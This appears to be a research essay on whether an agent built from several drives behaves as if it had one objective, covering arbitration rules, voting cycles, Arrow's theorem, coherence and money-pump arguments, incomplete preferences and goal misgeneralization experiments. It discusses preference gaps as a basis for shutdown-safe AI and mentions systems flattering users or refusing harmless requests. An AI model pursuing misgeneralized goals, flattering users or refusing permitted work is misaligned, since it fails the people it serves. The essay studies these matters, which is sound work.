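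With two drives and two options, the greatest-loss rule agrees with addition. Suppose one drive values the options at 10 and 6, and the other values them at 0 and 5. Both rules choose the second option, because a loss of 4 is smaller than a loss of 5 and a total of 11 is larger than a total of 10. With more options, the rules can disagree because the greatest-loss rule considers only each drive's favourite. With more drives, they can disagree because only the largest loss counts. If one drive would lose 4 from a change and two others would each lose 3 without it, the greatest-loss rule prevents the change because 4 is more than 3, but addition makes it because the two smaller losses total 6.

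In *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, Humphrys nevertheless expected rules of this kind to work better than collective ones. He also expected them to beat "Maximize the Best Happiness", his name for a rule that gives control to the drive that puts the highest value on its own favourite action. The important difference, he explained, is that the happiness rule leaves out how each drive would be affected by other drives' actions. Suppose the tidying drive values two actions at 10 and 9, while the battery drive values them at 0 and 8. The happiness rule picks the first action, because 10 is the highest value. The greatest-loss rule picks the second, because the battery drive would lose 8 under the first action, while the tidying drive would lose only 1 under the second.

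W-learning doesn't always find the drive with the greatest loss. When there are three or more drives, each drive's loss depends on which other drive is in control, and the algorithm tries only some of the combinations. The drive that ends up in control can therefore depend on which one was in control first.

### Sub-agents that report numbers

If drives can only recommend their favourite action, an arbiter will never consider an action that is no drive's favourite. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) instead had each sub-agent report a Q-value for every available action, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action now. Each sub-agent has its own reward function and does its own reinforcement learning. A central arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

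This is a more definite proposal than shard theory's "bids", but it goes wrong if the sub-agents use Q-learning, a standard method. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the learner will act optimally afterwards, by its own standard. A sub-agent that shares a body with others often won't be able to act that way.

For example, suppose the robot can start on b immediately or go into the hallway, from which it can reach a or c but no longer b. We can ignore any disadvantage of delay.

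| | Tidying sub-agent | Battery sub-agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on b | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Go into the hallway, by Q-learning | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Go into the hallway, by what actually follows | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With Q-learning, the tidying sub-agent values the hallway at 10 because the robot could do a next, and the battery sub-agent values it at 8 because the robot could do c next. The arbiter adds these values and sends the robot into the hallway, but the robot can't do both a and c. Once there, it picks a, for a total of 10, when it could have had 11. More experience doesn't help, because each sub-agent keeps basing its estimates on its own best next action.

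Russell and Zimdars fix this by using Sarsa, a learning method whose estimates are based on the actions the whole agent actually takes. The battery sub-agent then learns that the hallway leads to a and values it at 0. The total falls to 10, and the robot starts on b. They report that local Sarsa learning produces a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learning does not. The whole agent then has an effective objective, the sum of its sub-agents' rewards.

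The repair also changes what a sub-agent's values mean. The battery sub-agent's value for the hallway is 0 because the tidying sub-agent usually prevails there. If someone removed the tidying sub-agent, the 0 would be wrong until the battery sub-agent learned again. So we can't tell what a drive favours from its current values alone, because they may depend on the agent's other drives.

### When drives vote

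Apart from the vetoes and the active-drive rule, the rules so far use numbers for how strongly each drive favours an option. A simpler rule would use only each drive's ranking and let the majority decide between each pair of options. Suppose one drive ranks three options p, q, r, from best to worst, a second ranks them q, r, p, and a third ranks them r, p, q. The first and third drives prefer p to q, the first and second prefer q to r, and the second and third prefer r to p. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each drive's ranking is consistent. This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

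If an agent prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p, none of the three is best. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) explain in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* that if the agent compares options in pairs and drops each loser, the order of the comparisons can determine the winner. If it compares p with r first, it keeps r, which then loses to q, but if it compares p with q first, it keeps p, which then loses to r.

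Some sets of rankings never lead to circular majority preferences. Suppose the options are how long to tidy before charging, and each drive has a favourite length and ranks other lengths lower the further they are from it in either direction. If the number of drives is odd, majority voting will then always produce a consistent ranking, as the economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s.

*Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* discusses cases in which majority preferences are consistent until the agent can also choose random mixtures of the options, and then become circular. For example, suppose three drives score options x, y and z as follows.

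| | x | y | z | Coin toss between x and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Drive 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Drive 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

Among the sure options, y beats x and z, and x beats z. But the coin toss beats y, with the support of drives 1 and 3, and x beats the coin toss, with the support of drives 1 and 2. Since y beats x, the options x, y and the coin toss form a cycle.

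### May's experiment and McCulloch's circuit

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that people sometimes settle conflicts among their own criteria by majority rule. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he argued that anyone who judges options by many criteria can be expected to have circular preferences. In his experiment, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners.

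| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Candidate A is better than B on two of the three criteria, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. According to Moscati's history, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004), the students compared two candidates at a time, at different times, and could not declare a tie. Of the 62 students, 17 (27%) had circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as majority rule predicts, and that no student had the reverse cycle. Of the other 45 students, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence alone.

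May concluded that utility theory can't represent people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an informal experiment with hypothetical choices, though he also had a theoretical argument for it. Most of the students did not have circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can trade off one criterion against another, and are more inclined to do so when they notice that their preferences are circular.

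Two other early experiments seemed to support transitivity. In one, the economist Andreas Papandreou had 18 students choose between bundles of tickets to two kinds of entertainment, such as three basketball games and one concert versus two of each. Moscati reports that at least 704 of 810 cases were compatible with transitivity. He points out that Papandreou tested a probabilistic version of transitivity, so the result doesn't contradict May's. Papandreou's bundles also contained only two goods, so majority rule could not have produced a circle, because a majority of two criteria is both of them.

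The sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare the seriousness of 13 crimes. He found 341 circular patterns in the first session and 336 two months later, but over 90% of the first 341 did not recur. Rose attributed those that did not recur to carelessness and the rest to near ties. Carelessness alone explains May's result less convincingly, because careless students would probably produce at least some circular patterns in the opposite direction.

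More recently, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to tempt people into circular choices, and found that for some sets a circle could be the most common pattern. Three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes, illustrate the idea. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third, and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that will probably pay more therefore prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

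Circular preferences can also arise when one drive has priority over another. Bar-Hillel and Margalit discuss a rule, studied by the psychologist Amos Tversky, that compares options on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if the difference is small. Suppose the robot picks the plan that leaves more charge in its battery, but if the difference is under 5 percentage points, it picks the plan that clears more toys. Plan P leaves 60% and clears three toys, Q leaves 63% and clears two, and R leaves 66% and clears one. The robot prefers P to Q and Q to R because each pair differs by only 3 points and the first plan clears more toys. But it prefers R to P because R leaves 6 points more charge. Tversky selected people who seemed to use such a rule and correctly predicted their circular choices.

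In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch suggested how a nervous system could produce circular preferences. He reasoned that choosing between two incompatible acts requires a circuit for each act and a connection through which one circuit inhibits the other. If the circuits form a hierarchy, in which each one inhibits all those below it, the network can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. If the inhibition is circular, so that A inhibits B, B inhibits C and C inhibits A, at least one line has to cross another unless the network is drawn on the surface of a doughnut.

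McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy and calculated that six neurons were enough to build it. No theory that places all values on one scale could predict the behavior of an animal with such a network. He considered circular preferences a higher kind of consistency. Because experimenters had observed them, he concluded that "for values, there can be no common scale".

His network shows that a very simple circuit can produce circular dominance, which makes it harder to dismiss as a contrivance. But it doesn't show that brains or trained networks contain such circles, and one circle doesn't rule out a common scale for everything else an agent cares about. The circuit also ignores how strongly each drive is active, so A always suppresses B, even when A is weak and B is strong.

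### Arrow's theorem and the strength of drives

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other procedures besides majority rule have this sort of problem. His theorem is about combining people's rankings into a group ranking, but it applies equally to drives. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two drives, and we want a rule with four properties.

- Whatever the drives' rankings are, the rule produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
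- If every drive ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of two options depends only on how the drives rank those two, and not on how they rank anything else. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No drive is a dictator, meaning one whose strict preferences always prevail.

Suppose each drive ranks the agent's options, and a rule combines those rankings into one. Arrow proved that, with at least two drives and three options, no rule can always avoid cycles, rank A above B whenever every drive does, compare A and B using only the drives' rankings of those two, and prevent any single drive from always getting its way. Majority rule can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A strict order of priority lets the top drive decide whenever it prefers one option to another.

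The theorem only covers rules that use rankings, which don't show how strongly a drive prefers one option to another. In the evening example, the tidying drive ranks the options a, b, c, and the battery drive ranks them c, b, a. If b scored only 1 for each drive, these rankings would stay the same. But b's total score would be 2, against 10 for a and 8 for c, making it a poor compromise instead of the best option.

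If the drives' strengths are on a common scale, adding them up meets the other requirements. It ranks every option, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares a with b using only the scores for a and b. But the common scale is necessary. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each drive has its own numerical scale and nothing relates one scale to another. Nash's product doesn't need a common scale because it also uses the disagreement point.

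Many economists were reluctant to compare the strength of different people's preferences, because choices alone don't seem to reveal it. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) criticises this reluctance, blaming it on the influence of logical positivism, and calls Arrow's independence condition an unfortunate idea. Comparing drives inside one machine is easier in principle. If two drives send signals to the same output, the machinery that combines the signals determines how strong one must be to outweigh the other.

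Being able to compare the drives' strengths makes a consistent ranking possible but doesn't guarantee one. For example, the greatest-loss rule compares the drives' losses directly, 10 against 8, but the robot's choice between a and b still depends on whether c is available.

### What is known about current AI systems

Developers of current AI systems face a practical version of this problem because they want a system to be helpful, truthful, safe and respectful of privacy at once. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that many failures in such systems come from pursuing the wrong objective for the situation rather than from a lack of ability. They describe behaviour by a choice rule whose inputs are the available actions, estimates of how well each action meets each active objective, any constraints in force, the people affected, and the system's uncertainty.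 The available actions include answering, refusing and asking a question. The rule also includes a conflict-resolution procedure, which serves as an arbitration rule.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum gives the same answer whenever the scores are the same. Suppose an assistant scores its replies only for helpfulness and clarity. Giving out a home address scores 9 and 8, and declining scores 2 and 8, whether the address belongs to the user or to a stranger. No choice of weights can make the assistant give the address in one case and decline in the other. They stress that this doesn't rule out weighted sums in general. A third score for privacy risk would separate the two cases, and this is a legitimate way to describe the outcomes more finely because people have good reason to care about privacy.

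They doubt, though, that privacy should always be included in the sum, since enough helpfulness could then outweigh a violation. They would treat some objectives as hard constraints in certain contexts, which is like letting one drive rule out particular actions. If the constraint stays the same, the agent can still rank all outcomes that are certain. But a strict constraint on gambles breaks the continuity axiom, because even a tiny chance of a violation outweighs any amount of help.

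Zhou and colleagues also define when one number is good enough. A metric must rank actions much as human or institutional judges do, rarely recommend violating a constraint, and hold up under stress tests. This standard concerns what a system ought to do, but the ranking test could be adapted to check whether a system has an effective objective, by measuring how well one function predicts the system's own choices, including in situations unlike those used to fit it.

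For each rule, the table gives conditions under which the resulting choices fit one function, and a pattern of behaviour that would be evidence for the rule.

| Rule | One function fits if | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | the ratios between weights stay fixed | picks compromises, whether or not other options are available |
| Multiply the gains | the disagreement point is fixed and there are no gambles | prefers a coin toss to either extreme |
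| The active drive decides | the same drive, or one strict order of priority, governs every context | passes over good compromises |
| Each drive can veto a change | the drives never conflict | sticks with whatever it was doing |
| The drive with the most to lose decides | there are two drives and every choice is between two options | removing an option it didn't pick changes its choice |
| Majority vote | the drives' rankings never form a circle | the order of comparisons changes the result |

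There is little direct evidence about which of these rules trained networks use, if any. Zhou and colleagues propose a field called objective mechanics to study how trained systems represent objectives and trade them off. They would treat failures such as flattering the user or refusing harmless requests as clues, but they present no measurements that would distinguish one rule from another.

The structure of the networks also leaves the question open. In a typical language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its scores for the next word from that total. But each layer's output can depend in complicated ways on what earlier layers did, so one drive could suppress another before the final sum, as in McCulloch's circuit, or a drive's weight could change with the context. Researchers have found signals inside maze-running networks that pull the network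 towards particular places, but finding these signals isn't enough to show how they combine. Running the tests in the table directly would help. For example, researchers could offer a system three options many times, withdraw one that it rarely picks, and check whether its choices between the other two change.

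## Does lacking one objective cost the agent enough to make it adopt one?

An agent whose drives respond to cues can trade its way from (4, 4) to (3, 3), as the agent with the lamps did, and end up worse off by every standard it has. You would expect a capable agent to notice this and stop. People in AI safety have built a general argument, called the coherence argument, on that expectation. Coherence means how well an agent's choices fit one utility function.

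1. An agent whose choices fit no utility function will, in some situations, end up with a dominated outcome, one that is worse than another available outcome by every standard the agent has.
2. Sufficiently capable agents avoid dominated outcomes.
3. So the choices of sufficiently capable agents fit a utility function.

If this argument is right, a bundle of drives is only a stage on the way to a single objective. The conclusion follows from the premises. The premise that capable agents avoid dominated outcomes is a prediction about how machines will behave, so no theorem could establish it. People have presented the other premise, that an agent without a utility function is open to such outcomes, as mathematics.

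In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems cited for this premise and found that none of them states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The closest is the complete class theorem, which shows that a policy for responding to observations escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

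The real support comes from money pumps, which are sequences of trades in which an agent gives something up to end with what it could have kept without trading. Suppose the robot prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p, and it has r. It gives up 1% of its charge each time to swap r for q, q for p, and p for r. It now has r again and 3% less charge. The robot can't easily escape by refusing to give up any charge. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent that prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, so there should be some sacrifice, however small, that it would make to get it.

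Foresight is a better defence. Suppose the offers stop as soon as the robot declines one. When it has q, it can work out that taking p would lead to r. It prefers q to r, so it declines p and keeps q, having paid 1% for an improvement. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on an agent that knows in advance every trade it will be offered. Gustafsson gives such pumps for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But Thornley points out that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so much of the argument depends on whether incomplete preferences are costly.

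### Gaps, and a committee that nobody can pump

An agent can choose between two options without ranking one above the other or treating them as tied. Thornley distinguishes this from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not make them prefer it. No utility function can represent that person's preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg with the dollar.

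Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that people have gaps in their preferences throughout ordinary life. They would revise decision theory to advise people with such gaps rather than call them irrational.

A bundle has gaps in its preferences when each drive can veto a change. Alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in his 2019 post *Why Subagents?* that a committee with this rule can be sensible. It keeps whichever pizza it already has, mushroom or anchovy, so it has no ranking of the two. But it can't be money-pumped, because every trade it accepts leaves at least one member better off and none worse off, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with something missing.

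Wentworth's main example was a financial market. Traders accept only the trades they like, so nobody can money-pump the market as a whole, but he argued that its preferences depend on which traders have grown rich and that no single utility function fits them. He also argued that if an agent's preferences contain no cycles, we can describe the agent as a committee that works this way, however incomplete those preferences are. Decision theory has related results. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and finds that representing the agent then takes a set of expected utilities instead of just one.

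These results are about how we can describe an agent and don't show that it contains members with vetoes. An agent that adds up its drives' scores has no gaps in its preferences.

### From A to B to A-minus

Suppose the robot can end the day in one of three ways.

| | Floor | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | clear | 20% |
| A-minus | clear | 19% |
| B | cluttered | 90% |

The tidying drive favours A and A-minus equally, and both over B. The battery drive favours B, then A, then A-minus. So A is better than A-minus, but B is not ranked against either. In Gustafsson's terms, A is a "sweetening" of A-minus.

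Wentworth's committee would keep A. But a robot with no preference between A and B might swap A for B, and later swap B for A-minus. It would then have the same clear floor but 1% less charge. According to Thornley, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

Thornley replies that the robot's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It ends up worse off only if it ignores the first swap when deciding on the second. He proposes that the robot never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, a robot that has turned down A for B may keep B but may not swap it for A-minus.

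He also needs to show that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent passes up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. The agent must then take C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. If it were, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have kept A because it could foresee that both later options were worse.

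A robot that refuses A-minus after giving up A has in effect acquired a preference for B over A-minus, and so has begun to fill the gaps in its preferences, but only for cases where it has already given up A. If it chooses between B and A-minus without ever having had A, it may still take either. To fit one function to both cases, we would have to count what the robot turned down as part of the outcome, as Maurice did with his holidays.

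To follow the policy, the agent has to remember the options it has turned down, which an agent with a single ranking doesn't need to do. This disadvantage is much smaller than the coherence argument requires.

### Agreeing to trades in advance

A committee with vetoes could avoid losses and still miss gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that it does miss them, reversing Wentworth's earlier conclusion. They had a practical reason to revisit the question, since Thornley had proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that are safe to switch off. An agent with a stable gap between running and being off would use no resources to bring about either.

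In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

Three times, someone offers to replace John and David's current pizza with one chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, which would lower his utility from 2 to 1, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni, which would lower his from 3 to 2.

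So they make a contract before the offers begin. John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

The contract would be unfair to David if pepperoni came up far more often than any other topping, because he would keep losing his anchovy and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell fix this by making the contract partly random, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose the pair start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. John always gives up his veto, and a single draw at the start decides whether David gives up his, with probability 7/9. These are the chances, out of 125, of ending up with each pizza.

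| | Both keep their vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 61 | 61 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 21 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 35 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 |
| Cheese | 1 | 1 |

The contract turns 6 chances of mushroom into 6 chances of pepperoni and changes nothing else. Pepperoni is worth one point more than mushroom to each of them, so each one's expected score rises by 6/125 of a point, from 3.02 to 3.07.

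Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever one option is better than another and some third option is unranked against both. If no three options are related in this way, one utility function fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that only preferences that fit a utility function are stable, because an agent with any other preferences has a reason to sign a contract, make a commitment or modify itself.

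They present this as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract, but not when they trade. John and David must also agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that appeal to both.

John and David are people and can negotiate, but shards, by LawrenceC's account, do no planning by default, so it is hard to see how they could strike such a deal. Something else would have to do it for them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or the training process could adjust an agent's preferences beforehand. Their conclusion therefore depends on what training does.

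Giving up a veto isn't always an improvement, either. Before conceiving, a couple may have no preference between a daughter and a son. Once they have a daughter, they would refuse to exchange her for a son and a small sum of money, and few people would advise them to commit in advance to accepting the trade. They are attached to the child they have, and a list of outcomes like the one for pizza leaves out this attachment.

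Wentworth and Lorell also apply the argument to markets. They note that most economists deny that a typical real market behaves like one utility maximiser. If the economists are right, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But this can also count against there being strong pressure to adopt one objective. Financial markets are full of people looking for profits, so if the contracts are still missing, arranging them probably often costs more than it brings in.

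### Choosing whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. He calls an agent that does neither invulnerable. Under his decision rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It rejects a plan if it prefers another, even one it can no longer follow, and picks freely among the rest.

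Petersen proves that an agent using this rule while reasoning backwards from the end is invulnerable, even when chance affects what happens. The agent's preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

For John and David, "keep both vetoes" is one plan among many. With the offers described above, they would both do better if both always gave up their vetoes. David would then expect 3.06 and John 3.10, compared with 3.02 each if they kept them. An agent following Petersen's rule would therefore discard the plan with the vetoes, without anyone signing a contract. So gaps alone don't produce the missed gains in the pizza example, which come from judging each trade on its own.

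Petersen then asks whether an agent that follows the rule for long enough will eventually act as if it had no gaps, which he calls trammelling. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in another direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off for the water.

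This part of his case is a conceptual argument about agents that know what choices lie ahead. For agents that meet choices they hadn't thought of, he proves limits on trammelling. None occurs if the new choices bring no new final outcomes. If they do bring new outcomes, some gaps can close, but not all. If outcomes fall into classes and the agent can compare only outcomes in the same class, it can still choose freely among the best outcomes of the different classes, however many decisions it makes.

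That limit is less useful for a bundle of drives than it looks, because it assumes that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Suppose two drives score three outcomes at (5, 1), (6, 6) and (1, 5). Under vetoes, the robot can compare (6, 6) with each of the others, because both drives prefer it, but it can't compare the others with each other, so the outcomes don't divide into separate classes. The proof of invulnerability still applies because it doesn't need this assumption.

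In the discussion under Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For switching off an AI system, he cares about how the agent actually behaves, not which other plans it would have been willing to pick. Petersen answered that the agent's willingness to pick those other plans is the evidence of a gap. An agent with a gap that picks B from A, A-plus and B today might pick A-plus from the same three tomorrow, which an agent with a strict preference for B would not do.

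Each position seems partly right. Critch and Russell's result implies that when the drives share the same beliefs and the agent can randomise, any plan that isn't dominated maximises some fixed weighted sum of the drives' utilities. So while the agent carries out one such plan, we can fit an effective objective to what it does, as Wentworth suspected. But the agent's preferences don't determine the weights, and the next time it faces the same situation it may pick a plan that fits different ones. Whether we should say it has one objective depends on how much of its life a single plan covers. If it plans everything once at the start, it will look like a maximiser from then on.

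Wentworth has also objected that most possible trades never come up in small decision trees like the one with A, B and A-minus. He expects such cases to matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen's theorems hold however many choices there are, but a large number may make the rule hard to follow. Twenty yes-or-no offers in a row allow more than a million sequences of answers, and an agent with little time can't compare them all. Fixed weights at least let it score every outcome on the same scale. This could favour agents with one objective in realistic environments, but the reason would be the effort saved, not losses caused by gaps.

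### How strong the pressure is

AI Impacts lists four conditions under which the risk of loss would lead an agent to make its preferences consistent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences that it can't easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must also regard the loss as a reason to become consistent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Katja Grace, the page's primary author, concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that for all we know it is often too weak to matter.

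An incoherent agent's chance of loss depends a lot on whether other agents are around to exploit it. *Agency and Coherence* contrasts an environment without other agents, where traps come up at random, with a population of coherent agents that look for incoherent ones to exploit. Suppose the robot with circular preferences loses 3% of its charge each time it goes round. If the three offers that take it round come up in the right order once in a hundred days, it loses an average of 0.03% a day, and hardly anyone would redesign it for that. If another agent takes it round thirty times a day, it loses 90%. *Agency and Coherence* adds that developers usually train machine-learning models without rivals, so training pushes them somewhat towards coherence, but less than competition would.

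Even when others try to exploit its inconsistent preferences, an agent has easier defences than adopting a complete and consistent set. It could refuse to deal with a trader who has cheated it, or to make certain kinds of exchange. One reply to Grace, in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?*, mentions sacred values, which people often won't trade for ordinary goods. If someone's views about one kind of value are inconsistent but they never trade it for the other kind, the inconsistency can't spread to their choices about the other kind.

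The three defects differ in how hard they are to repair. A gap is the easiest, because the agent can follow Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule without ever acting against a preference. A reversal caused by a cue is harder. The agent with the lamps could also refuse any trade that would leave it with less of everything than it once had, but under lamp B it strictly prefers such a trade, so to refuse it the agent must override the drives active at that moment. A cycle such as p, q and r has no best option to settle on, and if the agent has turned down all three, Thornley's policy rules out every one of them.

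### Which way the agent would change

In her post, Grace asks why an incoherent agent should want to become more coherent. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They could sell two apples for $4 and then buy four apples, without minding either step. They could also go from four apples to two. By their own evaluations, then, two apples are as good as four. If we tell them that they are losing apples, they can reply that each exchange was fine. Evaluations that justify everything justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace adds that people nevertheless seem to become more coherent over time, and she asks for an explanation that would also apply to unfamiliar AI minds.

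One of the replies compares the process to a market, where prices become more consistent because many people look for discrepancies to profit from. This explains why an agent would become more coherent if somebody gains from removing its inconsistencies, but it doesn't show that the agent itself has a reason to become coherent. Another reply says that Grace's question is too abstract and that the answer is obvious in concrete cases.

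Part of this puzzle disappears if the agent is a bundle of drives. If every drive is consistent and they all rank outcome A below outcome B, then no drive favours accepting A over B. The person with the apples has no such fixed standards. A training process can also supply a standard from outside, because a lower score counts against the agent however the agent judges the outcome.

But a reason to avoid dominated outcomes is not a reason to adopt any particular objective. The robot that prefers p to q, q to r and r to p can stop the pump equally well by reversing any one of these preferences. Reversing the first puts q on top, reversing the second puts r on top, and reversing the third puts p on top. The agent with the lamps could settle on the weights it has under lamp A, those it has under lamp B, or any fixed weights in between. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice among completions to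 bargaining, and in the pizza example a random draw decides whether the pair end up ranking pepperoni above anchovy or equal to it.

AI Impacts expects agents that reform their preferences to stay close to where they started. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. That seems plausible, and it narrows the possibilities, but settling on eleven or fourteen would protect the agent just as well.

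## Does training merge several learned goals into one?

Training could give an agent one objective even if the agent has little reason of its own to adopt one. But reinforcement learning adjusts behaviour according to the reward that follows it, so it learns only from situations the agent meets during training. If two drives would favour different actions in a situation that never comes up, no reward or penalty pushes the agent to settle the conflict.

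Suppose a family rewards its household robot for tidying and for fetching what people ask for, but nobody asks for anything while there are toys on the floor. Training strengthens both drives. When a guest later asks for tea with toys on the floor, the robot's choice depends on how strong each drive happens to have become.

Even when two goals conflict during training, the conflict may be too rare for training to resolve. Suppose the wrong choice loses the robot 10 points, but the conflict arises in only one episode in a thousand. A robot that always chooses wrong loses an average of 0.01 points per episode. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.05 points of the best possible, the robot can keep making this mistake.

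*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally studies this problem as goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal. The paper shows that this can happen when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when training minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the best it could have got. The robot's regret in the conflict is 10 points, however rarely the conflict arises. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than random sampling, though they didn't always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. These methods also need a simulator that can produce the conflict.

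Penalising conflict between drives doesn't have to merge them, either. Suppose the robot loses reward whenever it tidies while a guest is waiting. Training could remove the tidying drive, turn tidying into a means of pleasing people, or keep both drives but lower the tidying drive's activation weight when a guest is in view. All three changes could earn the same reward in training, but only the second makes one drive serve the other.

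### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on simple video games in which the goal usually coincided with something else. In CoinRun, the agent earned 10 points for reaching a coin, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

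Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it, and more randomisation increased this further. Training can therefore act on a conflict between goals even when the conflict is rare, because the agent gets no reward if it misses the coin.

The maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues kept a mistaken goal for longer. The reward was for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

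In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes they even tried to reach the pictures of keys in their inventory display. The agents kept pursuing what had been a means to reward even when it no longer led to any.

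Different parts of one system can also learn different goals. These agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic gave lower values to the positions beyond it. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

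### Inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the same project, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some point, which they called the decision square. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A formula raised this to 82.4% using three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The greater each distance was, the less likely the network was to reach the cheese.

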